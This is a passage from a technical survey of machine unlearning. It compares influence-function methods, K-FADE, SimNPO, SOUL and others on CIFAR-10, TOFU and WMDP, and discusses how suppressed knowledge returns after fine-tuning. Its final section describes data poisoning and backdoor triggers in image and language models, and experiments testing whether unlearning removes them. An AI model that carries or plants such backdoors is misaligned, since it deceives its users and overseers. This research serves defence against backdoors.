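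Guo and colleagues' certified removal also relies on noise, but they can calculate how much to add because the loss is convex and they have a bound on the leftover gradient. Without such a bound, adding more noise hides more of the forget set but damages the classifier more. Fisher forgetting also assumes that the edited and retrained networks have similar weights, which is doubtful when the loss has many minima.

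Georgiev and colleagues fine-tune the network to match predicted outputs, so they don't compare weights. Their predictions come from networks trained from scratch, so the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps don't arise, and there is no Hessian to invert. They still assume that the effects of separate examples add up. They also prove that in a simple convex setting this approach outperforms several methods that update the weights step by step.

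The fine-tuning step could use predictions from any attribution method, including influence functions, which need no extra trained networks. But predictions from influence functions would follow the PBRF, so fine-tuning would move the network towards the PBRF instead of the retrained network. Much of the method's accuracy depends on the thousands of training runs used to produce its formula.

### Whether an inexact direction is still useful

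Bae and colleagues defend influence functions by arguing that most of their uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not require the exact leave-one-out effect. In a test on handwritten digits with a tenth of the labels changed, they ranked the images by each image's influence on its own loss. The top tenth of the ranking contained about 60% of the wrong labels, compared with 10% expected from a random order. Similarly, an influence estimate that points only roughly towards the retrained network might still help with removal.

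In September 2026, Wu and colleagues put a version of this idea to a controlled test. They studied Deep Perturbation Learning (DPL), which Song and colleagues had published in 2023 as a way to improve ordinary training by slightly altering the images and labels. To adapt it to deletion, Wu and colleagues alter the images so that ordinary training on them moves the weights in roughly the direction that the influence formula recommends. They first compute v = H⁻¹g, where g is the average gradient on the forget set. Then, for an image x, they calculate the change in pixels

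δ = gradient with respect to x of ⟨gradient of the loss on x, −v⟩

where the angle brackets denote an inner product. Adding a small multiple of δ to the image turns its gradient towards −v. A training step subtracts the gradient, so the weights move towards +v.

They tested three claims about this direction, from strongest to weakest:

1. Fine-tuning on the altered images removes the forget set by itself.
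2. When another method does the forgetting, the altered images help to preserve accuracy on the retain set.
3. The altered images give a faster start to AMUN, an unlearning method that searches for small changes to the forgotten images that make the network misclassify them, then fine-tunes on the results.

Each claim was tested against its own simpler alternative, with a pass mark set in advance. The main tests used ResNet-18, the 18-layer network in their random-deletion experiment, and removed 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images. Each test used three seeds, which fix the random choices in training and in selecting the forget set, and an exact reference was retrained for each seed.

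### Errors in the code

Before running the final comparisons, Wu and colleagues checked the code and corrected an error. The code calculated δ on images that had been randomly cropped, flipped and rescaled in colour, but added it to the original images, so a change meant for one pixel could land on another. The changes to the labels were so small that they were lost in 32-bit arithmetic, which left the labels unchanged. Any effect that an earlier test seemed to show from altering labels had therefore come from the fine-tuning itself.

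AMUN's code had a similar fault. It applied limits meant for ordinary pixel values to rescaled ones, which had a larger effect than anything in the influence calculation. In the first seed, the standard three-step version of AMUN differed from the retrained network by an average of 3.81 across four measures (accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, and a membership-inference statistic). With pixel values handled correctly throughout, the average fell to 0.78.

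A check on a second dataset, Tiny ImageNet, showed that the released evaluation code omitted the colour rescaling used in training, which lowered the original network's accuracy from 57.59% to 12.28%. The networks in the direct-deletion test on this dataset scored below 12%, so Wu and colleagues treat that comparison as inconclusive.

### Results of the three tests

DPL failed as a direct deletion method in all three seeds. The table shows results for the first seed, using the DPL run that came closest to the retrained network, which favours DPL. SalUn, an existing method, changes only the weights most closely tied to the forget set.

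| Network | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership statistic | Average discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.58% | 94.39% | 12.38 | 0 |
| SalUn | 99.04% | 94.27% | 10.04 | 1.75 |
| AMUN | 99.72% | 93.47% | 2.92 | 3.94 |
| Best DPL run | 100.00% | 94.53% | 0.48 | 4.37 |

The DPL network still classified every forgotten image correctly, and its membership statistic was the furthest from the reference. Stronger changes to the images raised the loss more on the forget set than on the retain set, but badly damaged test accuracy. At a strength that preserved accuracy, the two sets differed by the equivalent of one image in 1,024 after a short round of training.

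Wu and colleagues then fixed the settings and compared DPL with the same fine-tuning on unaltered images. DPL increased the average discrepancy by 0.063 and 0.033 with two seeds and lowered it by 0.011 with the third. The improvement was too small to pass, and accuracy on the retain and test sets fell slightly.

The evidence for the weaker claims was only slightly better. When used to help preserve accuracy, DPL passed in one of three seeds. In one of the failures, it raised retain and test accuracy by nearly 1.4 points but moved the network further from the retrained reference. When used as a starting point for AMUN, it never beat both simpler alternatives in the same seed, and calculating the direction made the whole process 30% to 36% slower than the faster alternative.

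Wu and colleagues limit their conclusion to random deletion, and say that three seeds are too few to rule out a small benefit in preserving accuracy. A more serious limit is that their influence calculation was inaccurate. They approximated H⁻¹g with 20 rounds of conjugate gradient, which left 98.5% of the initial error in the equation they were solving. After 80 rounds, 98.0% remained, and the resulting pixel change pointed in a very different direction from the one after 20 rounds (cosine similarity 0.22). The study is therefore good evidence against this method as people can currently run it, but weak evidence against an accurately calculated influence direction. It also shows that solver error, which Bae and colleagues found to be small in their experiments, can be large in others.

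### IMU: influence as a weight for each image

IMU, the method that Fan and colleagues propose, asks less of the influence estimate. It uses gradient ascent to do the forgetting and uses influence only to decide how hard to push on each image. To keep the calculation small, it treats everything below the network's final layer as fixed. It then estimates how much the loss on the whole forget set would rise if a given image were removed:

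score of image x = (1/N) × g_Fᵀ H⁻¹ g_x

Here N is the number of training images, g_F and g_x are the gradients on the forget set and on x, and all quantities are for the final layer. Images with negative scores get zero weight, and the others get a weight based on the square root of their score. Gradient ascent then changes only the final layer. The method does not need the retain set, since it estimates even the Hessian from the forget set.

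Fan and colleagues report strong results for deleting a whole class from CIFAR-10 but, as the table shows, much weaker results for deleting a random tenth of the data. "Output distance" measures how far the network's outputs on the retain set are from those of the retrained network.

| Test | Measure | Retrained | Gradient ascent | IMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class | Forget accuracy | 0.00% | 0.48% | 0.18% |
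| One class | Retain accuracy | 99.98% | 75.89% | 98.93% |
| One class | Output distance | 0 | 3.59 | 0.07 |
| Random tenth | Forget accuracy | 94.33% | 99.04% | 98.64% |
| Random tenth | Retain accuracy | 99.93% | 98.75% | 99.06% |
| Random tenth | Output distance | 0 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The class test is easy to pass without removing much. Blocking the network from answering "dog" would reduce forget accuracy to zero, and accuracy on the other classes could not fall. IMU does something similar by changing only the final layer, and it worked just as well when it used only the most influential 5% of the class's images. The features below that layer are unchanged, so a new classifier trained on them could recognise the deleted class as well as before. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen layers may be vulnerable to probing, and suggest combining their weights with updates to more of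 the network. However, when they let IMU change every layer, retain accuracy fell to 63.48%.

Random deletion is closer to Wu and colleagues' test, which used the same dataset, network and share of the data. The original network classified 99.47% of the forgotten images correctly, so IMU closed only about a sixth of the gap to the retrained reference. IMU's output distance was the largest of the seven methods, though the differences were small. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the corrected version of AMUN reached forget accuracies between 95.0% and 95.6% without calculating influence.

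Fan and colleagues also tried deleting a random half of CIFAR-10. IMU had the smallest output distance, but the result is hard to interpret because the retrained network classified 73.00% of the forgotten images correctly, against 80.56% of the test images. Under random deletion those two figures should be nearly equal, so something else probably differed between the two sets.

The accuracy of the influence scores is also uncertain. Fan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.992 between scores from the final layer and scores from the whole network, but this does not show whether either set matches the effect of retraining. At about the same level of forgetting, test accuracy was 89.14% with the whole-network scores and 92.31% with the final-layer scores, so the scores' usefulness does not seem to come from calculating influence more completely.

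The influence weights may still be useful, which would be consistent with the defence of influence functions. In the class test, Fan and colleagues replaced them with simpler weights and kept the other settings the same. Retain accuracy was 98.62% with the influence weights, 94.43% when each image was weighted by its loss, and 91.66% when each was weighted by the length of its gradient. The comparison with unweighted gradient ascent is less clear. Its figures match those of the ordinary gradient-ascent baseline, and Fan and colleagues don't report a version with equal weights that changes only the final layer, so we can't tell how much of IMU's large advantage over gradient ascent comes from influence and how much from leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

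## A language model and facts it should no longer state

The influence estimate predicts a network that does worse on the deleted example and otherwise changes as little as possible. The developer of a language model may want such a network, although it was the wrong target for an image classifier judged against retraining. If a chatbot recites a stranger's medical history or helps with biological weapons, the developer mostly wants those answers to stop and the chatbot's other answers to stay the same.

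*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the influence calculation to stop a language model from stating particular facts. Its method, K-FADE, first measures how much moving the weights in each direction changes the model's outputs on text about other subjects. It then makes the forget set less probable by moving the weights mainly in directions that change those outputs little.

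### Deriving the K-FADE step

Write θ for the current weights and Δ for the change to be found. Let F(θ) be the average loss on the forget set, which should go up. To measure the damage elsewhere, K-FADE uses the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token and is zero only when they are identical. The aim is to maximise

F(θ + Δ) − γ × (average KL divergence between the old and new predictions on the retain set)

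where γ sets how much the retained text counts. The KL term compares the model with its old self, so the retained text doesn't have to come from the training data.

For a small change, the forget loss is close to a straight line:

F(θ + Δ) ≈ F(θ) + gᵀΔ

where g is its gradient. The KL divergence needs a different approximation. It is zero when Δ is zero and can never be negative, so it is at its lowest point there and has no slope. The first term that matters is quadratic:

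average KL divergence ≈ ½ ΔᵀGΔ

where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, computed on the retain set. Putting the two approximations together leaves gᵀΔ − (γ/2)ΔᵀGΔ to maximise. Its gradient with respect to Δ is g − γGΔ, which is zero when

Δ = (1/γ) G⁻¹g

This edit is the influence estimate H⁻¹g, except that the Gauss-Newton matrix G replaces the Hessian H and the edit's length can be chosen freely. McKinney and colleagues compute the curvature only from the examples that stay, as Guo and colleagues do in certified removal. When they included the forget set in G, the edits became less specific. Unlike Guo and colleagues, they have no bound on the error.

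A model with two weights, a and b, illustrates the effect of G⁻¹. Suppose that the predictions on retained text depend almost entirely on the sum of a and b, so that G has 1 in both diagonal entries and 0.9 in the other two, and that the forget loss rises with a and does not depend on b. Gradient ascent raises a alone. Raising it by 1 adds 1 to the forget loss and ½ to the KL divergence. The Gauss-Newton step raises a by 1 and lowers b by 0.9, which keeps the sum nearly constant. It adds the same amount to the forget loss but only 0.095 to the KL divergence, about a fifth as much. A method that keeps only the diagonal of G also raises a alone, because it discards the entries that describe how a and b jointly affect the predictions on retained text.

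The full update has two more parts:

Δ = α (G + λI)⁻¹g / √(gᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g)

The damping term λI keeps the weights from moving very far in directions where G has almost no curvature. The square root scales the step so that, apart from the effect of damping, its predicted KL divergence is α²/2, however long the gradient is. The same α therefore works for several steps in a row and doesn't need to be retuned when λ changes. Both approximations get worse as the step gets longer, so K-FADE can split a large change into several steps and recompute G before each one.

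The choice of forget loss depends on the task. To match a retrained model, McKinney and colleagues use the ordinary loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the next token in the forget set. When they only want to suppress certain outputs, they use log((1 − p)/p). Its gradient stays large when p is close to 1, while the ordinary loss has almost no gradient there, and it worked better when they needed many steps.

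### Approximating the curvature with K-FAC and EK-FAC

Like the Hessian, G is too large to store or invert for a language model. K-FAC makes it smaller by using the structure of the network's layers. A layer multiplies its inputs, a, by a matrix of weights, W, to get outputs s = Wa. For one token, the gradient for W is the outer product of two short vectors, the gradient for the outputs, d, and the inputs, a. This layer's part of G is the average of the products of every pair of entries in that gradient.

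K-FAC makes two assumptions. It treats weights in different layers as if they did not interact, and it treats a as statistically independent of d. The layer's part of G then splits into two small matrices:

A = average of aaᵀ

S = average of ddᵀ

Their Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S, replaces the layer's full block of G. The program can then apply the inverse to the layer's forget gradient, arranged as a matrix V, by calculating only S⁻¹VA⁻¹. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, W has 4 million weights, so the full block of G would have 16 trillion entries, while A and S together have 17 million.

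The two matrices also help explain how the method protects retained text. A measures which combinations of inputs are common in that text, and S measures which outputs most affect its predictions. Multiplying by their inverses shrinks the parts of the edit that depend on common inputs and sensitive outputs, and enlarges the rest.

EK-FAC corrects one of K-FAC's errors. K-FAC gives a set of directions in weight space and estimates the curvature along each as an eigenvalue of A multiplied by an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the curvature along each in another pass over the retain set, which adds one stored number per weight.

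McKinney and colleagues compared these approximations on Phi-1.5, a small language model, using the benchmark of invented authors described below. K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well. Using only the diagonal of G was much worse. The resulting model could eventually imitate the retrained model on the forget set, but only after much more damage to its performance on the retained text.

Fitting EK-FAC to all the retained examples took about as long as retraining on them, so it saved no time for a single request. K-FAC was faster, as was EK-FAC fitted to fewer examples, with only a small loss of specificity. With 900 examples, EK-FAC took about as long as SimNPO, a method that needs only gradients. K-FADE saves more time when the operator reuses the stored matrix, since trying a new step size or level of damping then takes very little time. In a separate test on models with 0.5 to 14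 billion weights, the time needed for EK-FAC grew roughly in proportion to model size. Both versions of K-FADE edit only the up and down projection matrices in the feed-forward layers, which hold 52% of the weights in Mistral 7B, an open language model.

### Gradient ascent, SimNPO and SOUL

Gradient ascent on a language model follows g directly, without G. As in the three-point regression, it can overshoot the right answer and then move away from it faster and faster, because −log p has no upper limit and its gradient grows as p falls. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to counteract this, but each step uses only a small batch of retained text, and the two terms of the objective conflict. In one test, K-FADE fits G to 4,000 sequences of 512 tokens, so each step takes into account about two million retained tokens.

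Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces −log p with a loss that levels off. As Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) write it in *Spectral Unlearning*, the method minimises

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where r is the probability of a forgotten answer divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a positive constant. The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). The multiplier starts at 1 for every answer and falls towards zero as the answer becomes less probable, so the push fades instead of growing.

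Because every answer starts with the same multiplier, NPO pushes just as hard on an answer that the original model gave a low probability as on one it gave a high probability. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) calls this dependence on the original model "reference model bias" and proposes SimNPO, which drops the comparison with that model. In the form given by *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), SimNPO's loss depends on the answer's average log-probability per token. Without an optional margin term, the multiplier becomes 2q^β/(1 + q^β), where q is the typical probability of a token in the answer. With β at 4.5, one of the values McKinney and colleagues used, the multiplier is 0.77 when q is 0.9 and about 0.00006 when q is 0.1. SimNPO therefore pushes hardest on answers that the current model still gives a high probability, and it has a built-in stopping point.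 However, that stopping point is the same for every answer, so the problem of missing targets that Georgiev and colleagues describe remains.

SOUL keeps an ordinary forget loss and changes the optimiser. Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, describe the step it borrows from an optimiser named Sophia. Leaving out some safeguards against division by zero, it is

new weight = old weight − step size × clip(m/h)

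where m is a running average of the weight's gradient, h is a running estimate of the loss's curvature along that weight alone, and "clip" limits the ratio to between −1 and 1. SOUL repeats this many times. It resembles K-FADE in dividing the gradient by curvature, but h covers only the diagonal. In the two-weight model above, SOUL would therefore miss the step that raises a and lowers b.

Choi and colleagues tested how much the missing interactions matter. They compared the statistics that several optimisers keep with the true covariance of the gradients during unlearning on a Llama model with a billion weights. The similarity was close to zero for optimisers that treat each weight separately, including Sophia. SOAP, which uses the same kind of two-matrix structure as K-FAC, came close to the highest similarity possible with such a structure.

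The practical gains in Choi and colleagues' tests were smaller. They scored each method on a scale that combines memorisation, privacy and general ability. A model retrained without a tenth of the authors scored 0.72. Gradient difference scored 0.56 with Sophia and 0.60 with SOAP, while NPO scored 0.68 with Sophia and 0.69 with SOAP, so changing the loss helped more than changing the optimiser. Their optimisers collect statistics from the whole unlearning objective, while K-FADE, which they did not test, uses curvature from the retain set alone.

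### TOFU: forgetting invented authors

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes a retrained reference practical by teaching a language model facts that it cannot have seen before. The benchmark has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, 20 for each. The researchers fine-tune a model on the full set, and the unlearning method then has to remove what the model learned about some of the authors. Rerunning the fine-tuning without those authors gives the retrained reference. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) therefore classes the benchmark as closer to untraining than to the removal of a whole behaviour.

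TOFU's main score for removal is Forget Quality. It starts with a Truth Ratio for each question about a forgotten author:

Truth Ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of the right answer

Each probability is averaged per token so that long answers aren't penalised for their length, and the right answer is a paraphrase of the one used in training. A low ratio means that the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones. Ratios are typically higher for a model that was never trained on text about the author, because it has no information that would favour the right answer.

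Forget Quality compares the ratios from the edited model with those from the retrained one using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds D, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, then calculates a p-value. This is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means that the test found no sign of a difference, and a tiny value means that the models clearly differ. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation:

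Forget Quality ≈ 2 exp(−nD²)

where n is the number of questions. McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, and removed a tenth of the authors, so n is 400. K-FADE took a single step.

| Model | Forget Quality | Model Utility | ROUGE, retained authors | ROUGE, forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
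| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| SOUL | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

ROUGE measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. Model Utility combines nine scores from questions about retained authors, real authors and world facts.

K-FADE has the highest Forget Quality by a wide margin, although a p-value makes the differences look larger than they are. By the approximation above, the gap D is about 0.05 for K-FADE, 0.11 for SimNPO and 0.30 for gradient ascent. The score also depends on the number of questions. If SimNPO had left the same gap with 200 questions instead of 400, its Forget Quality would have been about 0.2 instead of 0.02. When McKinney and colleagues removed only 5% of the authors, SimNPO did much better, scoring 0.63 to K-FADE's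 0.87.

The comparison also favours K-FADE somewhat. McKinney and colleagues tried a range of step sizes for it and reported the run with the best combination of Forget Quality and Model Utility, while SimNPO and SOUL used their published default settings.

SOUL's result shows why the forget set needs a target score. The retrained model still gets a ROUGE score of 0.41 on authors who were not in its training data, because a sensible guess shares many words with the right answer. SOUL lowered the score to 0.02, which is too low for a model that never saw the authors, and the distribution of Truth Ratios reveals the difference. Agarwal and colleagues counted lower scores as better in their own tests on TOFU, where gradient difference left a forget-set ROUGE of 0.52 with an ordinary optimiser and 0.02 with SOUL's. Gradient ascent's score in the table is too high, because the reported run stopped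 while the model still gave much of the correct wording. Going further would have ruined the model.

Forget Quality also has weaknesses. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that the score depends strongly on how the test words the right answer. Maini and colleagues also expected a model with random weights to match the retrained one on this test, since neither has learned the true answers. A high score therefore means little unless the model can still perform other tasks.

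### The damage to other authors

K-FADE kept most of the model's knowledge of the real world. Its ROUGE score on real authors was 0.90, against 0.92 for the retrained model. It did far worse on the 180 invented authors it was supposed to keep, scoring 0.52 against 0.98. These authors made up the retain set from which K-FADE calculated G, so the method was meant to protect the answers about them. Model Utility reflects little of this loss, because it falls only from 0.61 to 0.57.

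McKinney and colleagues don't explain the loss. One likely cause is that the model learned all 200 authors together, from questions in the same style, so the facts to keep and the facts to remove probably depend on many of the same weights. Zhao and colleagues found that such overlap was a problem for every method they tried on images. The quadratic approximation may also fail over a step long enough to remove 20 authors at once. An operator who had to delete 20 customers' records would not accept this much damage to the other 180.

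Some answers about the forgotten authors also stop making sense. SOUL's version, for example, answered in strings of Cyrillic characters. The original model says that one of these authors, Hina Ameen, writes mainly about geology. The retrained model, which was never trained on facts about her, makes up a fluent answer, that she writes horror. SimNPO's version answers "fiction", while K-FADE's version repeats fragments of her name. When asked to name the geology author born in Karachi, however, K-FADE's version invents a plausible name, much as the retrained model does. Forget Quality cannot detect the garbled answers because the Truth Ratio measures only the probability of sentences written in advance, not the text the model generates.

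### WMDP: suppressing hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) covers the case where nobody can list the training examples behind an ability. According to *TULIP* (2026), it has 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test knowledge related to weapons and attacks: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The forget set consists of research papers and code on related subjects, which illustrate the knowledge to be removed but aren't a record of where the model learned it. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore treat the benchmark as a test of behaviour unlearning, with no retrained model for comparison.

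McKinney and colleagues took four steps for biology and four for cybersecurity on Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion weights, with a retain set of mostly Wikipedia articles. They compared K-FADE with RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text by pushing it in a random direction, and ELM, which trains the model to give harmless answers on the forgotten subjects. MMLU tests general knowledge, and MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to rate the model's writing out of 10. The last column gives the average KL divergence per token between the original and edited models on answers to 30,000 everyday instructions.

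| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |

The three methods suppress the hazardous answers about equally well, but K-FADE changes ordinary answers less, a little over half as much as RMU does. McKinney and colleagues did not use these instructions to fit G, so the protection extended to text rather different from the Wikipedia articles.

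Severe damage to a few subjects may still not show in an average. The K-FADE model produces nonsense when asked how a virus enters a host cell, which is school biology, or when asked to compare two short DNA sequences. The RMU model fails to summarise a passage about smallpox, and the ELM model can no longer explain simple computer programs. K-FADE may have failed on biology partly because the retain set for the biology steps had only general Wikipedia text and no collection of harmless biology.

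Ataee and Triantafillou directly measured this kind of damage in other methods. They unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity from Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, and then tested it on the MMLU questions about virology, college biology and computer security. RMU cut accuracy on the hazardous questions by 48% of its original value, and on the harmless neighbouring subjects by 28%. Gradient ascent cut accuracy by 55% on the hazardous questions and 57% on the neighbouring subjects, and it also ruined the model's general ability. MMLU covers dozens of subjects, so its overall average barely changes when accuracy falls in only two or three of them.

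Some of the damage may be avoidable. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, also start with an edit based on K-FAC, then train the model to match the original on other subjects, rejecting any update that makes the forgotten answers too probable again. In a test on the Harry Potter books, this lowered the model's ROUGE score on the text from 98.7 to 6.3 (out of 100), while its MMLU score fell only from 46.4% to 43.3%, the smallest fall among the methods they compared. A similar repair reduced the internal changes left by several other unlearning methods without bringing the forgotten answers back, though it sometimes restored little ability. All these tests measured forgetting only by the model's outputs.

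Random guessing is a doubtful target for WMDP, because a model that had never read the hazardous papers but understood ordinary biology would probably beat it on some of the questions. McKinney and colleagues call closeness to random guessing a poor measure of unlearning, even though their method does well on it, and would prefer benchmarks that test specificity and resistance to fine-tuning.

### What returns after fine-tuning

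K-FADE does badly when the edited model is trained further. McKinney and colleagues gave the edited Zephyr models more training and repeated the biology questions. After only 200 steps, the models had regained nearly all of the score they had lost. Even training on Wikipedia articles restored the original score for RMU and ELM. K-FADE held up better on Wikipedia text, but it also failed when the new text was closer to the forgotten subject.

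A model that regains a fact while training on that fact may simply have learned it again. General Wikipedia articles are unlikely to contain the answers to hundreds of specialist biology questions, so the scores that returned for RMU and ELM must come mostly from knowledge that was still in the weights. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, reports that models also recovered forgotten facts after training on other, independent facts. It concludes that methods based on gradient ascent suppress knowledge instead of erasing it. The evidence that knowledge remained after K-FADE is less direct, because the model could have learned some of the answers from related papers, but 200 steps is very little training in which to learn a subject from scratch.

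A reference model retrained without the facts makes the comparison fairer, since it shows how quickly a model learns them when it hasn't seen them before. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports this comparison on TOFU with Llama 2. Models edited with gradient ascent or NPO quickly regained the forgotten answers when trained on them again. The paper's own method, DareU, slowed this relearning, but the retrained model learned the answers more slowly still, so the edited models had kept some information about the forgotten authors. McKinney and colleagues ran their fine-tuning test only on WMDP, so it is unclear whether K-FADE's good Forget Quality on TOFU would survive it.

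Resistance to fine-tuning does not prove removal either. Ataee and Triantafillou gave eleven edited versions of Llama 3.1 the same small amount of further training on WMDP. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, which was most of what it had lost, and a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30. The gradient ascent version regained about one point at most, but it had collapsed and could answer almost nothing. Versions that had barely changed also regained almost nothing, because the editing had not suppressed their answers. The test is informative only for a model that has stopped giving the forgotten answers and still works otherwise. All five such versions regained between 6 and 30 points.

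SimNPO was one of the five. *Simplicity Prevails* had reported that SimNPO resists relearning, so the result seems to depend on the model, the data and the amount of further training.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for the quick return of removed knowledge. A model's internal representation of a text varies a lot along a few strong directions and only a little along many weak ones. Existing methods mostly change the strong directions and leave the weak ones nearly intact. Fine-tuning easily restores the strong directions, but changes to the weak ones are harder to reverse. Models regained much less on WMDP after unlearning with a method designed to alter the weak directions, which supports the explanation, although the paper does not claim that the method prevented recovery entirely.

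In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed work published up to mid-2026 on gradient ascent, influence-based methods and edits confined to part of the network. They found no method that produced a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

A developer who keeps control of the weights can repeat the suppression after every round of fine-tuning. McKinney and colleagues store the K-FADE edit as a list of differences, one for each weight:

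stored update = edited weights − original weights

They then add the update to the fine-tuned model, which requires no new gradients or curvature matrix. This lowered the biology score again, even for a model that had trained directly on part of the forget set, and it worked better than re-applying the edits made by RMU or ELM. The score did not return fully to its level before fine-tuning. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model through an online service could add the update before making each new version available. The update does not protect a model whose weights are public, since anyone who fine-tunes the model can leave the update out.

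## Poisoned training data: whether an implanted behaviour can be taken out

Tests like WMDP have no reference model retrained without the relevant texts, because nobody can list the texts from which a language model learned about biology. In data poisoning, the source of a behaviour is known exactly, because someone has altered a small part of the training data to make the finished model misbehave. Flipped labels or "indiscriminate" poison lower the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a trigger is present, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. A targeted attack changes the model's answer to one particular input.

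A researcher who poisons training data knows which examples are poisoned and what effect the poison has. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) use this knowledge as the basis for a general test of untraining in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They poison some examples, train a model, run a removal method with the poisoned examples as the forget set, and measure how much of the effect remains. The target is zero, because a model retrained without the poisoned examples shows none of the effect.

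### Correcting the labels

An earlier study had more encouraging results. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, correct the bad examples instead of deleting them. Let d be the sum of the gradients on the corrected examples minus the sum of the gradients on the poisoned ones, all at the trained weights. They propose two updates:

first-order update: θ̂ − τd

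second-order update: θ̂ − H⁻¹d

The first-order update combines gradient descent on the right labels with gradient ascent on the wrong ones, and requires choosing a step size, τ. The second-order update uses the influence estimate to replace the old examples with the new ones, so it needs no step size.

In the three-point fit from the linear case, suppose that (1, 4) was a mistake for (1, 1). At θ = 1.5, the corrected point has a gradient of 0.5 and the mistaken one −2.5, so d is 3. The full Hessian is 6, and the second-order update gives 1.5 − 3/6 = 1.0, the same result as retraining on the corrected data. The influence estimate for deletion stopped at 1.083, but the update for this correction is exact because the Hessian depends only on the x values, which stay the same. The first-order update with τ = 0.1 gives 1.2. Repeating it overshoots to 0.9, because d is 3 at every θ and the step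 therefore doesn't shrink near the right answer.

Warnecke and colleagues tested both updates on CIFAR-10 by swapping labels between pairs of classes, such as cats and trucks. Their network had 1.8 million weights and reached 87% accuracy on clean data. The swapped labels lowered accuracy by about 10% on average. They then corrected the labels in batches of 512 and updated only the last, fully connected layers.

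With 2,500 wrong labels (5% of the training set), the first-order and second-order updates both brought accuracy close to that of a network trained on clean data, but neither restored it completely. Results steadily worsened as the number of wrong labels grew, and at 10,000 no method repaired the damage sufficiently. The first-order update took about 10 seconds and the second-order update 20.8 seconds, while retraining took more than 15 minutes. As network size increased, up to 42 million weights, accuracy stayed about the same and the time grew roughly in proportion.

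However, one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected data also came close to the original accuracy and took about as long as the first-order update. This experiment therefore gives little reason to calculate influence.

Fine-tuning did much worse in another of Warnecke and colleagues' tests, on a small language model trained on *Alice in Wonderland* with a made-up telephone number inserted many times. Of the methods compared, fine-tuning left the model most accurate at predicting the novel's text, but an attacker could often still extract the number. Both of their updates made the number about as hard to extract as retraining did.

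### Eight methods and four kinds of poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the images and, in the backdoor test, up to 355 of the 25,000 reviews. They gave each removal method the complete list of poisoned examples and allowed it up to 10% of the compute used in the original training.

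They tested eight methods. Four train the network further without the forget set: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added noise, fine-tuning only the last three layers, and retraining those layers from scratch. Gradient ascent uses only the forget set, and NegGrad+ combines it with training on the retain set. SCRUB trains the network to match its original outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks weights that matter mainly for the forget set. None of the eight uses an influence-function update, such as the second-order update of Warnecke and colleagues.

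Besides indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poison, they designed a harmless kind to detect small traces of the forget set. They add random noise ξ to some training images and keep a record of it. The noise hardly affects accuracy, but training leaves a faint trace of it in the weights. To look for the trace, they take the original image without noise and calculate g, the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels. The score is

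⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε × length of g)

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the network does not depend on ξ, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any dependence shifts the mean. Pawelczyk and colleagues set a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise, then count how much of the planted noise it flags. A perfect removal method would lower that share to 1%.

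The table shows results for the image network with 1,250 poisoned images. The indiscriminate and noise columns come from separate experiments.

| Network | Accuracy, indiscriminate poison | Accuracy, noise poison | Planted noise flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 69.6% | – | 3.1% |
| Retrained | 89.2% | 90.6% | 1.0% |
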